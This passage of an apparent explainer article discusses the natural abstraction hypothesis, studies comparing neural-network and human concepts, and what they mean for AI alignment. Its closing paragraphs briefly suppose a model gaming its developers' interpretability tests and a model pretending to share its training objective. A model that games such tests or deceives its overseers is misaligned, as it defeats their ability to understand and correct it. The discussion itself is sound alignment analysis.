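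Raugel and colleagues also trained networks on 10 million everyday photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells. The kind of image affected the match, and the highest scores overall came from the largest models trained on the greatest number of everyday photographs. Satellites and microscopes record the same physical world as everyday cameras, so learners may need to observe similar parts of that world, at similar scales, before their concepts match.

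*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compares language models with the brain activity that speakers and listeners share, and reports that the models converge with people on only some dimensions of meaning.

### The argument for alignment

Alignment researchers care about human-compatibility because it could make part of their problem much easier. If the things people care about are natural abstractions, a model that predicts the world well will already have concepts for them, and developers won't have to define "forest" in terms of pixels. They will only have to locate the concept inside the model, perhaps with a few examples, and build the system's objective from it. In one version of the plan, a network learns to predict unlabelled data, and a second system with access to its concepts then learns what people value from labelled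 examples.

In 2020 Wentworth thought there was about a 70% chance that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that the things people care about are natural abstractions. By the end of 2021 he had raised this to at least 85%. By the things people care about, he meant the inputs to human values, such as trees and people. Some readers took the earlier figure to be about human values themselves, but Wentworth said he was less certain about those.

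Two people can share the concept of liberty and still disagree about how much safety to give up for it, so a machine's having the concept doesn't settle how it would make that trade-off. Arguably, a model that understands humans well should learn their values too, since values are a property of humans in the way that branching patterns are a property of trees. But values are harder to infer from behaviour than branches are from a photograph, and they vary between cultures. Wentworth said that arguments from this variation were the main kind that made him doubt whether human values are a natural abstraction.

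Labels create another difficulty because they record what a person approved of, and people make mistakes. If a fake sometimes fools a rater, the concept "what the rater will approve" fits the labels better than "what the rater wants", and a capable model may contain both. One suggestion is to use labels so noisy that predicting the rater's mistakes gives a model no advantage. A critic doubted that noise would be enough and replied that making this work would amount to solving the well-known open problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report the information it has rather than what a person would believe.

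### Whether concepts depend on goals

Which information is worth keeping may depend on the learner's goal. Mahner and colleagues' survey provides some direct evidence of this, because it includes 25 networks with the same architecture and training images but different tasks. Dimensions were most universal in networks that classified objects or scenes, followed by those that worked out three-dimensional structure, and least universal in a network that removed noise from images. All of these groups scored well below the typical model in the survey, perhaps because each network had only one narrow task. A system with unusual goals might therefore develop unusual concepts even if it had the same training data as other systems.

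Wentworth answers that goals and experience affect which abstractions a learner uses, while the world determines which are available. People with no concept of snow would immediately recognise it as a distinct thing if they travelled somewhere snowy. This defends the claim that abstractions are natural, but it helps developers less, because they can't find a concept in a model that has had no reason to learn it. General-purpose language models have this problem less than narrow models do, because predicting human text requires information about most things people discuss.

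### Where concepts come apart

Two concepts can agree on every ordinary case and differ on unusual ones, as "food" and "yellow" did until the taxi appeared. A powerful system that searches for the best way to satisfy a concept may find those unusual cases. People could easily miss the problem. When Mahner and colleagues generated images to maximise the dimensions of VGG-16, the images looked like what the human labels described. Only a direct comparison with human dimensions revealed that the "animal" dimension also responded to cages. Rare concepts may be a particular weakness, since Bangachev and colleagues found that models agree less about rare words than common ones.

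Some researchers expect models' concepts to match people's best at intermediate levels of ability. On this view, weak models have confused concepts, models of roughly human ability have human-like ones, and much stronger models have concepts that people don't. Wentworth expects that a person could usually learn even the unfamiliar concepts, at least until machines become powerful enough to use concepts too large to fit in a human brain. Quantum mechanics, for example, would have been very hard to explain to someone two hundred years ago, but probably not impossible. If so, people could eventually understand a strong model, but this would not help much if the model acted before anyone had learned its concepts.

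If the best concepts for a task are not human ones, training a model to be easy to interpret could also backfire. The model might learn to score well on its developers' interpretability tests while still relying on concepts they can't understand.

### Having a concept and acting on it

A model can contain an accurate concept of what people want without pursuing it, just as a person can understand a rule and break it. In the steering experiments described earlier, the direction that best detects truthfulness in a model is not the one that most affects its answers, which is a mild form of the same gap. Developers who found the concept would therefore still need a reliable way to make the model's decisions depend on it.

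Natural abstractions might make deception either more or less likely. A model has to understand its training objective before it can pretend to share it, and the more natural the objective is, the sooner the model will understand it. But a natural objective is also easier to instil through training, so the model may adopt it and have no reason to deceive. The hypothesis doesn't determine which outcome training will produce.
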